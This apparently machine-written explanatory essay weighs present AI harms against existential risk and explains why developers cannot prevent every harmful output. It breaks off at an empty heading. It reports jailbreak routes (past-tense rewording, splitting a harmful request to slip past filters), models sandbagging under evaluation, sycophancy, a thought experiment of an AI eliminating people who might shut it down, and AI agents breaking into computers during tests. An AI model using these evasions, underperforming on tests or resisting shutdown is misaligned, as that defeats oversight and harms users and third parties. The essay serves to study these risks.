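# Present AI harms, future AI risks and the limits of anticipating harmful outputs

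## What the two disputes are about

General-purpose AI systems are computer programs that can do many different tasks, such as writing text and code, making pictures, answering questions and, increasingly, operating other software for users. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week. The report came out in February 2026 and grew out of the AI safety summit that governments held at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the work, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers.

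*Harmful output* is text, images, code or actions from an AI system that do damage or help somebody do it, such as a fake nude picture of a real classmate, dangerous medical advice or working malware. The first dispute is about whether money, staff and testing time should go first to the harms that AI systems already cause or to the severe risks that more capable systems may bring. The second is about whether developers can anticipate and prevent every harmful output of such complex systems.

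Because developers cannot currently prevent every harmful output, someone has to decide which ones to work on first. Bengio and colleagues find no combination of safeguards that is perfectly reliable. They note that developers still cannot fully stop their systems from explaining to users how to commit crimes, even though this failure is well known and plainly harmful.

That order is contested. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated *Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which set out how they plan to manage risks from more capable models. Most of these concentrate on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and systems that act outside human control. A few cover other harms (the chipmaker NVIDIA lists unlawful discrimination, the developer Cohere child sexual exploitation), but Bengio and colleagues note that sexual images made without consent and unlawful surveillance receive less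 emphasis. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues that the greatest immediate risk may be the disruption of people's working lives. It cites a study in which freelance job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared, and posts for image creation by 17% after image generators did. Bengio and colleagues, looking at whole economies, report no effect on total employment so far and some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Both findings can be true, since freelance posts can fall while total employment holds, but the case for putting work first then also rests partly on a forecast.

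### Present harm and future risk

A *present harm* is documented damage from AI systems in use. Sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people, are a clear example. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Schools have reported pupils using "nudify" apps on classmates, most of them female.

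A *future risk* is possible damage that has not yet occurred at the feared scale, so people have to judge it by forecast, test or argument. The usual example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in the relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

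The labels "present harms" and "future risks" refer to timing, but they also suggest differences in evidence and severity. The evidence for a harm may consist of recorded cases or of forecasts. The harm may be moderate or extreme, up to what laws and companies call *catastrophic risk*, meaning mass death or comparable damage to society, though each law or company sets its own threshold. People who argue about "present" and "future" often assume that these properties go together, so that present harms are well documented and fairly mild, while future ones are speculative and enormous.

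Sexual deepfakes do not fit the pattern, because they are a documented present harm that is also growing. Image generators have become far more realistic since 2022, and the monthly number of reported incidents involving AI-generated content has risen significantly since 2021 in a database kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. (Some of that rise may come from more reporting; Bengio and colleagues stress that good statistics on prevalence do not exist, partly because victims are reluctant to come forward.) A regulator who acts on deepfakes today is therefore responding both to harm that has already happened and to harm expected in the future. "Moderate" is also not an obvious description of the harm. It may be extreme for a child whose classmates pass around such a picture, and it counts as moderate only on a scale that measures the number of victims.

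The feared damage from AI-assisted biological weapons lies in the future, but testing models and restricting them already take staff time. Nobody has documented a mass-casualty attack that depended on a chatbot. Yet in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons.

Researchers often describe AI safety as the study of catastrophic risks from future systems, which leaves work on bias, misinformation and privacy at the margin. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) object to this boundary in *What Is AI Safety?* They propose a simpler definition, on which any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to the field. They argue that the boundaries of a discipline affect which research its members take seriously and which experts politicians consult. Their definition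 removes an arbitrary reason for ignoring a harm, but it does not rank harms. A funder who accepts it must still weigh the merits of proposed work on a biased hiring tool against those of proposed work on a possible pandemic.

The 2026 report shows how hard it is to separate present harms from future risks. Its first edition, in January 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. For the second, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left those subjects to other bodies such as a United Nations scientific panel. The second edition still covers deepfakes but no longer covers bias, although both are present harms.

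### One sudden catastrophe or many smaller harms

The most severe kind of risk is *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It seems the clearest case of a future risk, and critics who make the distraction argument hold that focusing on it takes attention and resources away from present harms. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions the assumption that existential risk and present harms are separate subjects.

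The conventional picture is of *decisive* existential risk, in which one abrupt, large-scale event ends humanity or cripples it beyond recovery. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks of an existential catastrophe as "the decisive moment of human history". A well-known thought experiment by Nick Bostrom shows how an AI system might cause one. Somebody gives a superintelligent system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without the danger of being switched off, so the system, without any malice, gathers resources and removes the humans who might stop it. Each gain in computing power makes it better at acquiring more, and nothing outside the system is strong enough to check the process.

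*Accumulative* existential risk instead comes from many smaller disruptions, none of them a threat to humanity alone, that weaken institutions and infrastructure until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but together change the climate. In her scenario, set in 2040, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, household devices have become entry points for criminals, surveillance has eroded trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then takes down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer believe official information do not cooperate with the recovery, unrest spreads, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. If the earlier disruptions had not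 weakened society, the same blackout might have caused severe but temporary harm.

If this is a real possibility, a strict choice between present and future makes little sense, because some work against today's disinformation or insecure software would also address existential risk. Kasirzadeh calls the separation of social from existential risks epistemically unsound. She wants different and complementary oversight for the two kinds of pathway: central control over the most advanced AI development, somewhat like the rules against nuclear proliferation, and a network of sector regulators who share data on how smaller harms compound.

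It is unclear how likely the accumulative pathway is. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. That is a good reason to expect a crisis to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, since most economies and supply chains recovered from the pandemic. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, and answers that the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring and for computer simulations, which she leaves to future work. The 2040 story is an illustration, with no estimate of its probability. Bengio and colleagues, whose writing group included Kasirzadeh, discuss the related idea that many individual losses of autonomy might add up to a wider social breakdown. They find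 the possibilities "highly speculative" and the methods for measuring them lacking.

Kasirzadeh's distinction reduces the conflict over priorities but does not remove it. She acknowledges that not every social harm has existential implications. Better rules on surveillance would also do little for someone mainly worried about the paperclip kind of catastrophe.

### How a model produces an output, and where developers can intervene

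The dispute about prevention turns on how language models work. A language model is the part of a chatbot that generates text, and it does so one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It takes in the user's request and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure with the longer text. This drawing is called *sampling*. The chance of a complete answer is the product of the chances of its tokens:

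P(answer | request) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the probability of one token given the request and all the tokens before it. Suppose that a user asks for bomb-making instructions and that the model gives a probability of 0.999 to tokens that begin a refusal and 0.001 to "Sure". About one answer in a thousand will then start with "Sure", and once that word is in the text, a helpful continuation usually becomes more probable too. The same request can therefore produce a refusal on Monday and a recipe on Tuesday. Developers can have the software always take the most probable token, or cut off the least probable ones before the draw. Either step reduces the variation, but neither makes the most probable answer a safe one, and a slight change in the wording of the request changes all the probabilities. With hundreds of millions of users, even very rare failures will turn up.

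Developers can reduce harm at three points. The earliest is training, which sets the model's probabilities. They can remove dangerous material from the data. For instance, leaving nude images out of an image generator's training set makes sexual deepfakes harder to produce. They can also have people rate the model's answers and adjust it towards the ones people like, though this can teach it *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. And they can train it to resist known attacks. This last method is limited because developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new ones, as Bengio and colleagues explain. One recent project collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

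*Filters* are separate programs that screen what goes into a model or comes out of it and block what they classify as harmful. Bengio and colleagues rate them as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but vulnerable to some attacks designed to defeat them. A user can also evade them by splitting a harmful task into questions that each look innocent. Someone who wants to steal a car, for example, may ask how to reach the ignition switch in one conversation and which wires to join in another.

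After releasing a model, companies monitor it for signs of misuse, close accounts, collect incident reports and update the model. This can catch failures that nobody foresaw, but often only after they have affected someone. It also depends on the company keeping control of the model, and a developer cannot recall a model that the public has downloaded.

### Deciding before the evidence is in

Governments that want to regulate AI face what Bengio and colleagues call the *evidence dilemma*. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to harm.

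Rules made early can miss later developments. Some governments, for example, use the amount of computation that went into training a model to decide whether it needs stricter risk management. Developers have since learned to improve results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, and a threshold based on training does not count that computation. The harm from waiting depends a good deal on the risk. There is solid evidence about sexual deepfakes because many people have already suffered from them, and a late law can still protect others. For an existential risk, proof of that kind would come too late to be useful.

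Tests before release might reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt, but a system's performance in them does not reliably predict how useful or how risky it will be in actual use. Bengio and colleagues trace this *evaluation gap* to three weaknesses in current testing. Many tests do not measure the ability they claim to measure, for example because a model can find the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut. Good scores do not guarantee good behaviour with real users. Testers also cannot think of every way in which a system that serves many purposes might fail.

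In one experiment, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as models without the fault. In other experiments, models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a pattern researchers call *sandbagging*, and models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to. The warm models' bad advice is the kind of everyday harm that chatbot users meet now, while sandbagging matters most when testers are looking for dangerous abilities, so the gap between test results and behavior in use is a problem for both sides of the argument over priorities.

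## The 2023 extinction statement and the objection that it distracts

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as ...". They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods behind current AI, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Politicians, philanthropists and many other academics also signed.

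The statement gives no probability of extinction, does not explain how it might happen, and proposes no policy. It does not mention bias, deepfakes or any other present harm. Someone could agree with it and still want to spend most of the available money on harms that people suffer now. But a "global priority" takes time that ministers, officials and researchers could spend on other problems, and critics objected to the statement for that reason.

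### What the critics objected to

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on racial and social bias in AI, spoke in June 2023 at RightsCon, a conference on technology and human rights. As summarised in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), she called the extinction story a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. She questioned the credibility of anyone who switches from praising the technology's potential to warning of its dangers. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch asked people to focus instead on known problems, such as misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy.

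Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a former Google employee, had made a related complaint earlier in May, after Hinton left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. She told the magazine Fast Company that the biggest risk came from the corporations that control AI, rather than from machines becoming conscious.

In June, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda and colleagues describe its two complaints. The first was that talk of doomsday feeds a race between nations to develop AI, which encourages investment, weakens calls for regulation and makes a war with AI-powered weapons more likely. The second was that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risks and rules, so other people go unheard.

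Gebru's charge is about motives, whereas Nature's second complaint would hold even if every executive were sincere. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, disputed the risk itself and called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". If she is right, attention to extinction is mostly wasted, whoever funds it. Otherwise, it may be justified even if it distracts from present harms.

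Some people in the industry also make the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, which was building large AI models, said that current problems deserved full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. An AI company can therefore benefit from dismissing the risk of extinction as well as from talking about it, so it is hard to tell who is sincere by looking at who gains.

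### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation.
- AI corporations frame public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future developments.

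The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. For each effect, the authors ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

Funding for generative AI, which produces text and pictures, grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that warnings of extinction caused this. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since its success attracted investors and made more people worry about the pace of development. They add that many warnings do not describe an all-powerful machine (some concern AI tools that could help design biological weapons) and that extra money could also pay for work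 on present harms. ChatGPT is a convincing explanation for the first surge of money, but talk of enormously powerful machines could still have attracted more later, and neither side has measured that.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that the executives signed the statement along with many people who had no stake in an AI company, and that the executives are prominent because they already had power and money. They add that tobacco and energy companies also dominated policy discussions, usually by playing risks down. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because an AI company may gain when investors and armed forces believe that its product is immensely powerful, whereas a tobacco company gains nothing when customers believe that cigarettes kill. Swoboda and colleagues concede that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from present harms. They consider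 this normal behaviour for businesses, with or without talk of extinction, and argue that such talk strengthens the case for regulating companies now.

They find little evidence that companies consistently steer public discussion towards the future. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini system "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. The authors also cite OpenAI whistleblowers, who complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks, and infer that OpenAI was trying to limit discussion of all harms. This is weaker evidence than the Gemini case, because a company can silence its staff and still choose what its chief executive talks about in public. The authors accept that corporate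 framing could distract if it were very abstract, dealt only with systems that do not exist, and explicitly played down current harms. They think this would be a risky strategy, since frightened voters and politicians tend to want more regulation.

On legislation, the authors point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills in 2024 on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. These were fair examples at the time, but they are now out of date. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Newsom signed a different law on catastrophic risks from the largest models that September. The authors grant that lawmakers could in principle write rules that burden companies only once AI reaches certain future capabilities,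 and that such rules could distract from present harms.

They reply to the second premise that more attention to one subject does not always leave less for another. Existential risk has many possible causes, so people who worry about it may become interested in other AI risks too. The authors conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, but they concede that talk of existential risk could cause some distraction, in principle and in practice. As an example of a trade-off, they describe someone worried about current harms who may want to clean bias and abuse out of training data, which on some accounts of existential risk would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. A team with funding for only one project would have to choose between that work and work on preventing a catastrophe.

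Risto Uuk, the second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The paper lists this affiliation under his name. Anyone can check the paper's reasoning, and the affiliation doesn't make it wrong. But much of the evidence consists of individual examples that the authors selected, so readers have more reason to ask which examples a critic of the institute would have chosen.

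The same paper examines another case for putting present harms first, one that doesn't depend on distraction. On this view, AI becomes dangerous only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, malice and belief in hype. Societies have good reasons to limit those failings anyway, and doing so would also reduce existential risk, leaving little need for separate work on superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues agree that many serious risks would shrink. But they object that the argument gives no reason not to do both kinds of work, and that researchers may have to study extreme scenarios to find out which human failings matter most. They also warn that humanity might get only one chance to respond to a superintelligent system.

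### When "if" becomes "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a more general objection in *If and Then: A Critique of Speculative NanoEthics* (2007). He criticised ethicists who were debating distant prospects of nanotechnology, such as radical enhancement of the human body. He observed that their arguments began with an "if" that described a merely possible technology and moved to a "then" that called for an urgent response, as though the possibility were already something people had to deal with. Nordmann regarded ethical concern as a scarce resource and thought such arguments wasted it on imaginary problems.

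An argument about AI can take the same form. Someone might say that if an AI system learns to improve itself without human help, it may soon become too capable for anyone to control, and conclude that governments must decide today how to control superintelligence. The conclusion sounds urgent only because it leaves out the condition that an AI system first learns to improve itself.

Rebecca Roache replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that limiting ethical debate to futures that seem likely would leave society badly prepared for unlikely ones. An improbable development can deserve attention if the stakes are high enough, and people have to think about a scenario before they can judge whether it deserves more thought.

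Both points can be accommodated by keeping the "if" visible as a probability. Suppose that a project lowers the chance of a disaster by an amount Δ, and that the disaster would do harm H. The expected benefit is then

Δ × H

and a very large H can justify work on an unlikely disaster. What matters for a budget, though, is Δ, which is the reduction that the money achieves, and this may be tiny even when the danger is great. Nobody knows Δ for extinction by AI, or the starting probability. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes the objection that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". Nordmann's criticism therefore still applies to anyone who multiplies a guess by an enormous H and treats the result as a measurement. It does not apply to someone who states the guess openly and funds research to improve it.

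### Three experiments on public concern

Researchers can test whether one worry crowds out another. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They *preregistered* the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results. The first took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

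Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group's headlines were about existential threats from AI, another's about its immediate harms, and the third's about its benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

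Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. *Capability* was how likely they thought AI was to cause a problem, or to be able to cause it. *Likelihood* was the chance of the outcome within ten years, and *impact* was how significant it would be if it happened. After the first study, the researchers realised that their capability question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they separated the two.

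Here are the effects of reading the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale. The adjusted P value accounts for the number of hypotheses (69 across the three studies). Researchers conventionally treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
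| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about what AI could do to humanity. If they had also made people less worried about immediate risks, the figures for those risks would be negative, but only one is. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that just misses significance after the adjustment. The larger third study did not reproduce it. Based on the unadjusted P value in that study, the true effect is probably between a fall of about 0.2 points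 and a rise of about 0.4 on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi call their results mixed and say that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more cautious than their title.

Participants in the third study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, regardless of which headlines they had read. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

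These results count against a simple version of the argument, in which a few frightening news stories make the public forget about bias and misinformation. They are much weaker evidence about budgets and laws. People answering a survey can give both risks nine out of ten, but a testing team with ten employees has to divide them up, and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. The public might go on worrying about biased hiring software while officials, who talk more often to AI companies than to rejected job applicants, assign their staff to work on loss of control. Nature's editorial was about who influences those officials, which an experiment with newspaper readers cannot test. Five headlines read in one sitting also cannot reproduce years of news coverage. The actual division of money and staff, for example at Britain's AI institute, is better evidence of whether concern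 about extinction draws resources away from present harms.

### What happened in 2023

In *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023), Erich Grunewald looked for real-world signs of distraction. He examined five kinds of evidence: new policies, internet searches, the Twitter follower counts of AI ethics advocates, funding for organisations that work on current harms, and a comparison with environmentalism.

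Governments were still acting on current harms, notably through Biden's executive order. Interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, had grown or held steady, and funders still supported organisations working on it. The environmental comparison was meant to show that people can worry about both long-term climate change and the pollution they breathe today. Swoboda and colleagues rely on much of this, and compare the 2023 British AI safety summit with climate summits, which also give most of their time to one global problem and less to habitat loss or air pollution.

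Grunewald considered none of the strands of evidence conclusive on its own. They cover only a few months after the statement, when ChatGPT was drawing attention to every AI subject at once. Funding for work on bias rose, but it might have risen faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. The evidence does rule out a collapse of interest in present harms during 2023, though it doesn't show how governments and funders have divided their attention since.

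### What AI researchers worry about

In April 2026 Nature reported that about 3% of AI researchers in a survey named existential risk as their main worry. This doesn't necessarily make the statement's signatories a small minority, because researchers could be concerned about existential risk without ranking it first.

The figure comes from a University College London survey, which more than 4,200 researchers answered, according to Tech Brew (2025). They responded in the summer of 2024, before the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The survey was nearly two years old when Nature reported on it. Of the respondents, 54% thought that AI had more benefits than risks, and 9% thought the opposite.

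The 3% comes from a question in which researchers were asked to name, in their own words, the one thing that most worried them about AI. Team members then coded the answers into categories by hand. The main coder reports in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential risk did not reach the top ten and that researchers' concerns were more varied and immediate than stories of extinction suggest.

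So 3% is the share who put existential risk first, not the share who think the risk is real or deserves funding. Each respondent named only one worry, so second and third worries went unrecorded. Someone who most feared terrorists with an AI-designed virus might have written "malicious use", and a coder could reasonably have categorized that answer separately from extinction.

In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked them how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian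 news site Portfolio, gives the details. The group invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues and analysed 1,580 responses. About one in ten replied, and researchers at the leading companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

The two surveys do not contradict each other. A researcher can think there is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and still worry most about disinformation, which is already here. But each question favours one side of the dispute. Asking for a single top worry hides concern about unlikely disasters, while asking for a probability of extinction suggests the idea to people who may never have thought about it.

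Some participants in an earlier round of the AI Impacts survey complained about this. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part. He objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions specified no mechanism for extinction, and that such vague ideas serve as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question.

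A newer poll is too small to settle much. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, most saw the main dangers in how people might use AI and in its effects on society. Yet 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, so some of the researchers held both views.

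### The resignation of September 2026

The dispute returned to the news on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Two senior researchers still at Anthropic publicly supported him, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). Evan Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned, and that companies carried on because of commercial incentives and a belief that they were racing less responsible rivals.

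Coxon's posts received more than 100 million views. Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit that week. Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress would lead to an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In the following days, Amodei called for slower development, and Altman and Elon Musk backed him.

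Many critics repeated the charge that such warnings are good for business. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", by which he meant using fear to obtain regulations that would protect it from competitors. Gebru used the same term from the other end of politics. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) records her view that executives advertise faulty and unreliable systems as superintelligent, and lobby for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws. Sacks and Gebru therefore disagree about whether the companies want regulations that keep competitors out or want to regulate themselves.

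Coxon had anticipated the charge and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He told Axios that he left Anthropic without equity, because he had been there for four months and employees must stay for six before any of their shares vest. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* also reports that he admitted he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He feared that pressure would make it do so later.

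The lost shares are good evidence that Coxon was not trying to raise Anthropic's value. They are weaker evidence about the company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and might benefit from a reputation for building something immensely powerful even if every employee was frightened. Sincere people can also distract others. But it is hard to find evidence that would count against Gebru's account of the companies' motives. In a November interview, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she said OpenAI and Anthropic had been stepping up such talk ahead of their share sales and were now using it as an excuse not to hold those sales.

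**Which experts people listen to.** A writer in the British magazine Prospect objected that journalists had hardly examined where the claims came from and had assumed that the people who make the technology know best. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, complained in the same article that critics end up in the "sceptics box". Nature made the same complaint in 2023, and the autumn coverage partly supports it, because a junior researcher's posts became world news although others had published similar warnings for years. But expertise in building AI is relevant to whether companies can control it, even if it gives little insight into policing or employment.

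Jack Stilgoe of University College London warned in Prospect that building regulation around a "future fantasy" would mean giving up on the technology that exists. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'*, however, reports that Coxon believes no company can responsibly build an AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. That same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to suspend AI development until the United States has a federal regulator. Both examples support Swoboda and colleagues' reply that fear of extinction can increase pressure for regulation, but they don't show whether such a regulator would spend much time on, say, biased hiring tools.

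The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* gives a concrete example of Stilgoe's concern. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army had used an AI tool called Lavender to generate lists of people to kill in Gaza, and that it often bombed them at home with their families. People controlled the tool and used it as they intended. The article argues that speculation about disobedient machines lets everyone avoid thinking about the harm people do with machines that work as instructed. It nevertheless accepts that the researchers' fears are more than fearmongering. It wants governments to nationalise AI companies and agree on something like the rules against nuclear proliferation, proposals that would also suit people who fear extinction.

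Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who formerly worked with Google and co-founded Adaption, rejected the extinction claim itself. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, she asks why the discussion centres on one future event without being "anchored to the evidence", and recalls that Altman thought GPT-2, a language model from 2019, too dangerous to release. She also suspects that a slowdown agreed among large companies would let them decide who else may build AI. The GPT-2 example shows that AI companies have raised alarms too early before, but a false alarm about a weak system is not much evidence about a far stronger one.

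Coxon and Hubinger did not claim that current systems could cause extinction. Hubinger called the risk from present models low. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon told CNN the worst they could do was hack into something and perhaps damage infrastructure. He feared systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them, and called the summer's testing accidents, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, "warning shots". Those accidents are evidence that companies can lose control of a system for a time. Whether that makes extinction likely depends on how quickly the systems improve, which people can only forecast.

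Most of the disagreement about extinction itself seems to be factual. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions that guests expressed on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about what causes what. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. More evidence may narrow such differences, but it would not necessarily end the dispute over distraction, because two people with the same forecast can still disagree about how much to help future generations at the expense of people whom AI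 is harming today.

Public opinion may have moved since Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments in early 2024. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents in an American poll warned of a moderate risk of this. The Nation quotes a similar figure from the data scientist David Shor, that 64% of voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. These polls worded their questions differently from the experiments, so the figures do not measure a change. They suggest that people now encounter the idea of extinction far more often than in the experiments' five headlines, and nobody has repeated the experiments under those conditions.

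The argument continued in October, when Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three, according to RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026). He compared companies that call the risk fake to tobacco companies that lied about lung cancer. Gebru had meanwhile widened her objection, telling CNN that scenarios of autonomous machines and of rivalry between nations both draw attention away from algorithmic discrimination, opaque decisions and the concentration of corporate power. Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports her remarks alongside a November warning from US senators that the protection of banks, hospitals and power systems might not keep pace with AI. That danger is nearer than extinction and, after the summer's break-ins, less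 speculative, but it takes up the same officials' time.

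## Britain's AI institute and the division of money and staff

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley Park summit, to test the most advanced AI systems and advise ministers on their dangers. The summit's organisers chose to focus on misuse and loss of control. They wrote that they did not mean to minimise misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, but thought existing international processes and national policies could deal with those better. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness.

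The new institute had similar priorities. According to Meyer (2025) in Fortune, it worked on the risks that AI could be used to make chemical or biological weapons and that people could lose control of a superintelligent system, with a "partial focus" on societal risks such as misinformation and bias.

### The change of name

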